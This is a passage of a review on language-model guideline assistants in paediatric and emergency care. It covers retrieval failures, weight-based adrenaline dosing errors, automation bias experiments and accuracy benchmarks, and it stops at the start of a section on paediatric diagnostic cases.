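# Language-model assistants in paediatric and emergency care: readiness, human review and automation bias

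## Guideline assistants, emergency care and children: the background

A guideline assistant is a software tool that answers clinicians' questions from clinical guidelines or medical literature, usually with citations. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate written replies to requests. Doctors and nurses in emergency departments and children's hospitals use guideline assistants during shifts to look up drug doses, treatment rules and criteria for tests. These assistants are a type of decision support, which is any software that offers clinicians patient-specific advice. Other types, such as dose calculators and the allergy alerts in electronic prescribing, long predate language models.

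The safety of such a tool depends partly on how often its answers are wrong and whether the reader notices. Both are harder to judge for a sick child in a busy department than for an adult in a quiet clinic, in part because of how the tools work.

### One question, followed through

Suppose a 24-day-old girl, born at term, arrives with a temperature of 38.6°C. She looks well, and nobody can find a source for the fever. The doctor wants to know whether she needs a lumbar puncture, in which a needle in the lower back draws off spinal fluid to test for meningitis. In the United States the usual reference is the American Academy of Pediatrics guideline of August 2021, *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old*, by Pantell, Roberts and colleagues. Its advice depends on the infant's age in days and, from 22 days, on blood markers of inflammation. It recommends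 a lumbar puncture for every such infant aged 8 to 21 days. From 22 to 28 days, the doctor should do one if the markers are abnormal, with some room to defer it, and may do one if they are normal. From 29 to 60 days, it is optional if the markers are raised and unnecessary if they are not.

Many guideline assistants would handle her case by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and the model writes its answer from the passages found. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a test on German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, presents RAG as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts.

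*Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* describes a store built from StatPearls, a medical reference work for use at the bedside. On 2 March 2025 the developers downloaded its archive of 9,559 files, each on a separate condition. They removed licences, credits and reference lists, recorded each file's web address so that answers could cite it, and indexed the rest for search. Such a store stays as it was on the day of the download until somebody updates it. Under the older American pattern, every febrile infant younger than 29 days received the full set of tests, a hospital bed and antibiotics. A store that still held a protocol from those years could return that rule for the 24-day-old, with a genuine citation. The newer rule can also become outdated, because the Academy's guidelines expire five years after publication unless it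 reaffirms, revises or retires them. For this guideline, the five years ended in August 2026.

Converting documents into searchable text can itself introduce errors. The rule for infants aged 22 to 28 days is in a flow chart, and a program that extracts the words from the PDF may lose the arrows, leaving "Perform LP" and "May perform LP" as separate lines among unconnected yeses and noes. Units can also be wrong. In the extracted text of one university-hosted copy, the threshold for procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, is 0.5 ng/ml under one flow chart and 0.5 mg/ml, a million times higher, under the next.

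A doctor might naturally type "Fever, 3 weeks old, LP?", but a three-week-old may be anywhere from 21 to 27 days old, and the guideline's rule changes at day 22. The question also omits that the infant was born at term and looks well, and the guideline covers only infants who meet both conditions.

The search compares meanings. Typically the software has split each document into passages and converted each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. This similarity is a rough guide to what a clinician needs. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, failures often came from searches that were too broad, from passages about a different clinical stage, and from passages that resembled the question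 but had no bearing on the patient. Passages about different age bands of febrile infants read nearly alike. An adult sepsis guideline shares much of their vocabulary, so an adult rule can appear in the results.

An assistant can also fail to retrieve a passage that matters. A footnote to the flow chart for babies aged 22 to 28 days counts a temperature above 38.5°C as itself an abnormal marker in hospitals that cannot measure procalcitonin. Pantell and colleagues noted that many American sites could not get timely results around the clock. The baby's temperature is 38.6°C. Her lumbar puncture is optional if the hospital measures procalcitonin and her markers are normal, but the footnote points towards doing one if the hospital cannot measure it. An assistant that retrieved the chart but missed the footnote would treat the lumbar puncture as optional in both hospitals.

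The model now writes a reply, which can depart from the passages. It may turn "perform" into "consider", blend two age bands, or fill a gap from the model's training. Physicians may still disagree with advice that follows the guideline. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on breathing support and agreed with only 65% of the recommendations, although 95% matched the guidelines. Wrong content was among their reasons. Citations show the doctor where to look, but a real link can sit under a sentence that the linked page does not support, and the doctor has to open and read the page to find out. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found far less invented content once the same models had a guideline to search. However, *Generative large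 language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of dementia care, cautions that retrieval does not by itself make an answer correct or safe for a given patient.

### Four kinds of assistant

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer the question about the baby without a store of medical documents to draw on. *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia*, a review of health technology, lists the weaknesses of a model used this way: its knowledge dates from its training, it may make unsupported statements, and clinicians have trouble seeing what its answers are based on. Many chatbots now also search the open web, which gives them more recent information but mixes hospital protocols with news stories and parenting sites.

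A literature assistant, such as the small StatPearls prototype, searches published papers and reference works. It would probably find the Academy's guideline, and perhaps European research on the same infants. The doctor gets a wide range of sources, but the rules from different countries may not agree, and the results don't cover what the hospital's own laboratory can measure.

Other assistants search only the guidelines that a hospital or health service has approved. If the local protocol accounts for the missing procalcitonin test, the answer can too. However, restricting the search leaves gaps. *New prediction rules aim to improve care for febrile infants*, from Children's National, points out that babies aged 61 to 90 days fall just outside the Academy's guideline. For a baby aged 70 days, the assistant should reply that the approved guidelines contain no rule, but it may instead apply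 the nearest passage, which covers babies aged 29 to 60 days.

The fourth kind is built into the patient record. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes one at a European university hospital that draws on patient data, internal and regional documents, and medical literature. After a pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over five months. A tool with access to the record could calculate the baby's age in days from her date of birth, which would solve the "three weeks" problem. It would also carry over any errors in the record, such as an outdated weight from a visit last winter.

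### What sets emergency care apart

A nurse drawing up a drug in an emergency department may have to stop for an alarm, a relative or the next ambulance. *Pediatric Readiness in the Emergency Department* (Remick, Foster, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on what departments need to treat children, recommends distraction-free zones for preparing medicines and precalculated doses to reduce the mental load during resuscitation. The American College of Emergency Physicians wrote the report with the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Surgeons and the Emergency Nurses Association, and the journal *Pediatrics* published it in February 2026.

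Treatment often has to start before clinicians have all the information. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can block breathing or collapse the circulation, Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) tells clinicians to start without a full history or a definite diagnosis, and to repeat the adrenaline after five minutes if the problems persist. A clinician who consults an assistant between the two doses has five minutes to type the question, wait, read the answer and open a source, while also looking after the child. The doctor with the febrile baby has longer, because the blood results take time to arrive.

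A guideline assistant suits some emergency questions much better than others. For resuscitation, Resuscitation Council UK (2025) recommends displayed algorithms, checklists and established paediatric drug charts, which staff can read without typing.

### What sets children apart

Normal vital signs change with age. In the 2025 Resuscitation Council UK guidelines, the normal heart rate is 110 to 180 beats a minute at one month, 90 to 160 at two years and 60 to 100 at eighteen. A rate of 150 is therefore normal in a baby but alarming in a resting adult. Blood pressure rises with age. A systolic pressure of 75 mmHg is the median at one month, but at eighteen a pressure below 90 mmHg is in the lowest 5%. An assistant that applied adult limits to a baby would raise false alarms about a normal pulse and, worse, could classify a falling pulse as normal.

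Doses depend on a child's weight, which staff often do not know. Weighing a child in an emergency can be difficult, so the council recommends using the parents' figure if they have one and otherwise estimating weight from the child's length. Any error in that estimate carries over into the dose an assistant calculates.

Most cases are mild, and serious illness is rare. More than 10% of febrile young infants have a urinary tract infection, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *infant fever* page, but blood infection is much less common. Pantell and colleagues cite a study of 4,778 infants that found it in 5.3% during the second week of life, 3.3% in the third and 1.6% in the fourth. For infants in their fourth week, an assistant that always ruled out blood infection would be right about 98 times in 100, and a doctor could use it for months and might never see a case it missed.

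In the United States, more than 80% of children who seek emergency care go to general departments, and about 70% of all departments see fewer than ten children a day. The country has over 40,000 board-certified emergency physicians but fewer than 2,500 paediatric emergency physicians. These figures come from the technical report of the American College of Emergency Physicians, which defines "pediatric readiness" as the equipment, staff skills, policies and safety checks that let any department treat a child properly. Departments assess themselves on a 100-point scale, and the median score is 69.5. Only departments in the top quarter, which score above roughly 88 to 93, show a survival benefit. In these departments, the risk of death is 76% lower for critically ill children and 60% lower for injured children. These are associations, and well-prepared hospitals may also differ in other ways.

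Having a named physician and a named nurse to coordinate children's emergency care is one of the strongest drivers of readiness. The share of departments with both fell from 42% in 2013 to 29% in 2021. A hospital without these coordinators may see the most use for a guideline assistant, but its staff are also the least practised at recognising a wrong answer about a child.

### A dose of adrenaline

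Take a child of 12 kg with anaphylaxis. The Australian Immunisation Handbook's *Recognition and treatment of anaphylaxis* sets the dose at 0.01 mg of adrenaline per kilogram, injected into the thigh muscle, up to a maximum of 0.5 mg:

12 kg × 0.01 mg/kg = 0.12 mg

The solution contains 1 mg per ml, so the nurse draws up 0.12 ml. If the decimal point is put one place too far to the right, the dose becomes 1.2 mg, ten times the correct dose for the child and 2.4 times the usual adult dose of 0.5 mg.

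In this case the equipment may reveal the mistake. The handbook describes 1 ml ampoules and advises a 1 ml syringe for small doses, so 1.2 ml would not fit the syringe and would need a second ampoule. An infant under 7.5 kg has less protection, because the dose in the handbook's table is 0.1 ml and the same slip gives 1.0 ml, which fits in one syringe and needs only one ampoule. The Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Anaphylaxis* guideline, updated in October 2025, warns that volumes below 0.1 ml are hard to measure and prone to tenfold overdose under stress.

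Current guidelines differ on the dose. Resuscitation Council UK sets doses by age band, and a child between six months and six years gets 0.15 mg, a quarter more than the 0.12 mg that the Australian calculation gives for a 12 kg child. The council describes the evidence for its recommended doses as weak and explains that they reflect what is safe and practical to draw up in an emergency. Both doses are correct, but a nurse who sees 0.12 mg on the screen and 0.15 mg on a wall chart has to recognise quickly that this difference does not matter, while a tenfold error would.

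In this example, a search for "adrenaline dose child" could also easily match the guidance for cardiac arrest. For a child in cardiac arrest, the 2025 Resuscitation Council UK guidelines recommend the same dose, 10 micrograms (0.01 mg) per kilogram, but into a vein or bone and with a maximum of 1 mg. In a patient whose heart is still beating, adrenaline into a vein can cause dangerously high blood pressure and disturbed heart rhythm. An answer based on that passage would therefore have the right dose per kilogram but the wrong route. A simple upper limit in the prescribing software, which the readiness report recommends, would stop the 1.2 mg dose without any language model, but it would not catch the wrong route.

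### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the assistant wrongly gives the 12 kg child's dose as 1.2 mg and the nurse injects it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Suppose the same child comes in with hives after eating peanuts, and the doctor asks the assistant how to treat hives. The answer covers only antihistamines. The doctor, who would ordinarily have listened to the chest, does not, and so misses the wheeze and gives no adrenaline. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards, since everything in the assistant's answer may have been true.

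A clinician who makes a bad decision after bad advice might have made the same mistake alone, so to identify automation bias a researcher has to know what the clinician would have decided without the tool. Two measures take this unaided decision into account. Adoption of correct advice is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the right answer, among those where the clinician was wrong and the assistant right. Resistance to wrong advice is the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer, among those where the clinician was right and the assistant wrong. The measures need to be read together, because a clinician who always ignores the assistant has perfect resistance but no adoption. Explanations for automation bias include workload and clinicians' trust in a tool that is usually reliable.

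### Kinds of evidence

Some studies test a model alone by asking it questions and scoring its answers. These tests are quick, can cover thousands of questions, and can show how often an assistant gives a wrong dose, but not whether a nurse would have caught the error. Other studies give clinicians vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Researchers can plant an error in the advice and count how many clinicians follow it, which they could not do with a sick child. However, the volunteers work at a desk, without alarms sounding or a parent in the room.

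Usage records and surveys from real shifts show who asks what and how often people open the sources, but they seldom show whether a decision changed or was right. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but clinicians cannot see its output, so researchers can measure its errors on real, messy information without exposing anyone to them. This also means a silent trial cannot test human review, which is the clinician's check of an output before it affects a patient.

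Only studies in which clinicians use the tool while caring for patients can show whether patients do better or worse with it, and for children these studies are the hardest to make large enough. If 1.6% of febrile babies in their fourth week of life have a blood infection, a trial would need about 3,100 such babies to include 50 with an infection.

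## Why clinicians accept wrong advice: theory and experiments with other decision support

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals had language models. Clinical researchers later found it among users of prescribing software, automated drug cabinets and computer-interpreted electrocardiograms. Those systems do not write paragraphs or cite guidelines, so their error rates can't be applied to a guideline assistant. The reasons people accepted their wrong advice are more likely to apply, because the people using a guideline assistant are much like the people in those studies.

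PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who went to an automated cabinet for a patient's dose of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A handwritten entry on the medication record gave the right drug, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The nurse noticed the mismatch but believed the screen. The error was discovered the next morning, when the patient had a slow pulse and low blood pressure.

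### Limited attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and automation bias shows in the decisions people then make. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to how people divide their limited attention.

A nurse with four patients can watch one thing closely only by taking attention away from another. The nurse naturally tends to neglect a job that a machine already does, particularly if the machine has been right every time so far. Skipping the check saves a busy nurse time and usually does no harm, so it comes to seem safe, and the nurse checks a little less next time. The habit becomes visible only when the machine fails. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift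 to the conditions in which people are least likely to catch an error.

Attention can also fail when someone is looking directly at the evidence. A person who expects the machine to be right may read a contradictory line without taking it in, or may take it in but give it too little weight, as the nurse at the cabinet did. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices were susceptible.

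If competing tasks were the whole cause, though, a doctor with one patient and a quiet room should be safe.

### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how hard it was to verify the machine's output in each task. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the output was hard to verify. Few of the studies tested the effect statistically against a control condition, so the pattern is only suggestive.

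A nurse can check a 0.12 mg dose of adrenaline for a 12 kg child with one multiplication. To confirm that a 24-day-old with a fever doesn't need a lumbar puncture, a doctor has to open the guideline, find the right flow chart and read the footnote about procalcitonin. This check takes about as long as looking up the answer without the assistant, and a busy doctor may well skip it.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribe for nine written patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous mistake, such as an overdose or a harmful combination. The software warned of the mistake in a third of the scenarios. In another third it missed the mistake and warned against a safe medicine instead, and in the rest it gave no warnings. The researchers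 told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug handbook.

Without alerts, the students missed the mistake in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the software failed to flag the mistake, the students made omission errors, missing it in 78% of scenarios. False alerts led to commission errors, with students withholding the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, against 7% without alerts. Overall, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 59% and wrong ones increased them by 87%. These percentages do not predict what would happen on a ward, because the students had little prescribing experience and no real patient to harm, and the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

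The system also logged how long the students spent in the handbook. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that students who opened the handbook spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. The share fell from 34% in scenarios with three medicines to 20% in those with eight. Multiplied by the median task times, these shares come to about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, so reading time did not rise in proportion to the number of medicines.

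Opening the handbook helped students reject false alerts, but 46% of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert still followed it.

In this experiment, the students who missed mistakes had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, although Lyell and Coiera had linked automation bias to high load. These findings can both be true if careful checking adds to mental load. The students who missed mistakes may have experienced a lower load because they checked less.

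### How often wrong advice prevails

Other clinical experiments found smaller effects. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis centred on a systematic review, pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who saw wrong advice with clinicians who faced similar cases without it. The clinicians made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions with the advice (54%) and on 172 of 407 without it (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. The 42% error rate without advice suggests that clinicians who agree with bad advice would often have made the same mistake alone.

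Three of the experiments tested computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses received orders for continuous drug infusions for children. The nurses missed errors on 38 of 72 occasions with computer-generated orders and on 29 of 72 with handwritten ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Goddard also collected studies that recorded each clinician's answer before and after using a decision aid. Clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the 6% figure, they also replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 12% of cases, so the aid did more good than harm. These percentages are based on all cases, including those in which the advice was correct. The rate at which clinicians switched to a wrong answer could be much higher among only the cases with wrong advice.

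Some evidence also comes from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would resist bad advice if they could see where it came from. In the study, 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states each read up to nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were as causes. Two vignettes had no AI prediction, to establish a baseline. Six included a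 prediction from either a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction.

Baseline accuracy was 73%. The standard model with explanations raised it by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor looking for pneumonia knows that bone density is irrelevant, but it takes extra effort to stop and treat the highlighted patch as a sign that the model may be unreliable. A guideline assistant's citation differs from these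 explanations because it leads to text that can directly contradict the answer. Only experiments with such assistants can show whether clinicians make better use of citations.

### Haste

There is less evidence than one would expect that people rely more on automation when they are in a hurry. Goddard planned to test this but could not recruit enough participants. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some students with a dose calculation, and it made no measurable difference, though the half-finished prescription stayed on the screen to remind them where they were. Outside medicine, some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

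Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct clinical test in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Everyone did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and wrong to varying degrees on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

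In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 assessments each), but the errors were larger with it. In these cases, estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. The countdown also increased the error in unaided estimates, but only from 13.6 to 15.3 points. Across all the images, participants moved closer to the model's figure with the countdown. Their reliance averaged 0.54 with it and 0.48 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it).

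Haste increased the model's influence on pathologists' estimates, as the attention theory predicts, but did not cause more reversals. The two results are compatible because a reversal required crossing the 25% threshold. A pathologist whose estimate moved from 60% to 40% under the model's influence had become less accurate but still counted as correct.

Neither half of the finding is very secure. With 19 reversals in each condition, a simple calculation suggests that the true difference could be as large as about four percentage points in either direction. The researchers compared error sizes using the same few cases, which varied widely, and did not test the difference for significance. The study had no second unaided round, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary variation when people judge the same image twice. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists normally feel pressure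 from a backlog of specimens rather than a countdown on each one.

The distinction between the size of an error and the number of reversed decisions is useful in emergency care. A rushed doctor who estimates a child's weight and then sees an outdated figure in the record may shift the estimate further towards that figure than a doctor with time to think. It is not yet known whether haste would also lead doctors to change a correct "yes" to a lumbar puncture into a "no".

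The advice that caused the reversals also corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and reduced the average error, from 15.3 to 12.2 points with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. A department that removed the tool to avoid errors made in haste would also lose these gains.

### Errors that clinicians rarely meet

A tool's good record can lead clinicians to accept its wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. They deliberately made the first ten ratings correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Part of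 each gap must come from correct AI ratings helping the radiologists, so the gaps overstate the harm done by wrong ones, but the wrong ratings clearly misled even very experienced radiologists.

In that experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of them. A tool in use at a hospital should fail much less often, which brings a different difficulty. As it becomes more accurate, clinicians meet fewer errors, get less practice at recognising them and have less reason to look. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one:

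| Share of answers that are wrong | Average checking time per error found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Few emergency doctors would keep checking for 33 hours to find one mistake, and stopping sooner does not seem careless. Lyell and colleagues conclude that making the software more accurate, the intuitive way to reduce automation bias, leaves clinicians less able to notice when it fails. They base this on research into monitoring tasks, because the clinical experiments did not compare more and less accurate versions of the same tool.

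A more accurate tool can still make patients safer, even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and clinicians catch 80% of them, ten get through. If a better tool gives ten wrong answers in 1,000 and clinicians catch only 20%, eight get through. Patients are slightly safer, but human review now stops two errors instead of 40. A hospital that still relies on review as its main safeguard is mistaken, because its safety now depends mostly on the tool's accuracy.

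The trade-off gets worse if the remaining errors cluster in the cases that matter most. Clinicians learn to trust an assistant from its answers to common questions. After months of reliable answers about adults, it may answer a question about a newborn just as fluently but incorrectly, and the doctor will not have seen it make a mistake recently.

### When outcomes contradict the system

Clinicians might still learn from what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with the same invented disease, one at a time. A supposed AI system had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The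 labels were meaningless, and physicians could have worked this out from the outcomes.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they rated it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

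Their own treatment choices helped to hide the truth. At those rates, the expected recoveries in the two groups are:

"High" patients: 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

"Low" patients: 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 48%

A physician who only watched which group did better would have seen the labels confirmed. The useful comparison was between treated and untreated patients with the same label, but a physician who treated 89% of 30 patients had only about three untreated patients for that comparison.

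The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect; 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and they rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was unproven, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the early decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the experiments do not show that AI labels influence doctors more than human ones would. An earlier version with lay volunteers did not present the labels as AI-based and produced much the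 same result.

In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly the labels influenced their treatment choices, so a hospital could not reduce that influence by giving such a tool only to sceptics. Emergency staff also get poorer feedback than these physicians did, because a child they send home may get worse and go to a different hospital, or recover despite the wrong treatment.

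### Rejecting good advice

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). Goddard observed in 2012 that clinical researchers had deliberately studied disuse far more than overreliance.

Disuse, or rejecting good advice, can easily do more harm than accepting bad advice. Suppose a doctor would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly alone, an assistant would answer 95 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The doctor would be wrong and the assistant right on 19 questions, while the reverse would be true on only four. A doctor who rejected good advice on half of the 19 would lose more correct answers than one who accepted bad advice on all four. This count ignores severity, and one missed case of meningitis can outweigh many smaller errors. In practice, the doctor and assistant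 will also tend to fail on the same hard questions, which reduces both numbers.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and rare diseases produce many of them. Among febrile babies in their fourth week of life, 1.6% have a blood infection. An alert that detected 90% of these infections and wrongly went off for 10% of the other babies would give about 14 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 babies. A doctor who dismissed every alarm would be right seven times out of eight but would send home nearly all the infected babies the alert had found. Experience would mislead the doctor into ignoring alarms, just as experience with a tool that is nearly always right misleads doctors into trusting it too much.

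People also reject advice for reasons unrelated to the tool's track record. In the prescribing experiment, students missed a mistake despite a correct alert in 8% of scenarios, and in all of these they had read the warning and overridden it. Many explained that the patient usually took the medicine or had a condition that needed treatment, neither of which makes a prescription safe.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the balance with the weight of advice:

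weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor guesses that a child weighs 10 kg, sees 14 kg on the screen and settles on 11.2 kg, the weight given to the advice is 1.2 ÷ 4, or 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite about the same average for people receiving advice in general. When the advice is independent and as good as one's own guess, it makes more sense to move about halfway, here to 12 kg. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.54, so clinicians do not always undervalue a machine's advice. But clinicians can average near one half and still judge advice poorly, if they move halfway towards good and bad advice alike. The pathology staff discounted poor advice somewhat but never fully disregarded it.

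More experienced staff tend to reject advice more often. The more experienced pathology staff relied less on the model, which would help them avoid its errors but make them less accurate when it was right. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an analysis of a randomised experiment with vignettes, senior doctors and doctors who distrusted AI were reluctant to accept an AI system's listed diagnoses. The system was correct in only half of those cases, so some of their reluctance was justified.

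## How accurate the assistants are when tested alone

Whether a doctor is right to overrule an assistant depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by testing the model alone and scoring its answers against a reference, such as the text of a guideline, a child's final diagnosis or the urgency level a triage nurse chose. The share of correct answers in the tests below ranges from 20% to 96%. This range only partly reflects differences between models, because the tasks, search software and strictness of scoring also differ. All the models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, some by more than two years.

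### Guideline questions

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (August 2026) used a German guideline on mouth cancer. In the first round, six systems answered 50 questions three times each, and three surgeons rated all 900 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A custom version of ChatGPT with the guideline averaged 3.80, while four models without it averaged between 2.54 and 2.86. The custom version also ran on a different model, GPT-5, so its higher score in this round could be due to the guideline, the model or both.

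In the second round, five models answered the same questions with and without the guideline. The search matched passages by both keywords and meaning, and gave the model the five best matches. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each answer against the correct one, with no indication of whether the guideline had been available. It also flagged false content, meaning claims that were invented or that contradicted the correct answer or established knowledge.

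| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | False content without | False content with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance, but false content fell sharply in all five models. Average answer length also fell, from 484 words to 264, which helps clinicians who have to read the answers between other tasks.

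The surgeons could tell the two kinds of answer apart 98.5% of the time even without the citations, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected. Claude's scores agreed closely with the surgeons' and may share the same bias. The most reliable evidence therefore comes from the search logs, which require no judgement. The search returned 92% of the guideline sections that the questions required. Between 51% and 89% of citations matched a retrieved passage, depending on the model.

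About one answer in 25 still contained false content. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the right section directly, without a search, its answers contained no false content and its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96. Much of its remaining error had therefore come from the search.

The measured rate of false content also depends on who checks the answers. In the first round, the surgeons flagged false content in 1.3% of the answers that Mistral Small 3.2 gave without the guideline. In the second, Claude flagged it in 36% of the model's answers to the same questions. A hospital comparing the hallucination rates of two products should first check that both vendors counted the same things as hallucinations.

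An older test shows that models answer less accurately with a weaker search. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested models from 2024 on 85 questions about stroke and narrowed neck arteries. Without the guidelines, GPT-4o-mini answered 20% correctly and 33% wrongly. The rest of its answers were incomplete or slightly inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. With retrieval, it answered 58% correctly and 15% wrongly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 71% correctly and 11% wrongly.

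The four models with retrieval gave 50 wrong answers between them. In 40, the search did not retrieve the information needed. For example, it did not distinguish surgery on the neck artery from stenting, or it returned a table that the conversion to text had made unreadable. In eight, the model misread a relevant passage, such as one giving the age limits for an operation to relieve pressure on the brain. Vague questions caused the other two.

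Claude 3.5 Sonnet never misread a good passage, and later models should do at least as well. But no model can use a passage that the search misses. In a separate test of 384 questions, the search method behind these answers missed the right passage about a quarter of the time. A simple keyword search missed it 18% of the time, but the test may have favoured keyword search because a language model wrote the questions from the passages and may have reused their wording.

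Neither test involved children. A missed passage or a misread age limit could change the advice about a lumbar puncture for a febrile infant.

### Paediatric cases

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 23 doctors on 80 cases from a children's hospital in Turin. The models and doctors gave a main diagnosis and two alternatives for each case, based on a vignette containing the history, examination and vital signs. A correct main diagnosis scored one point, and a correct alternative or an imprecise answer scored part of a point.

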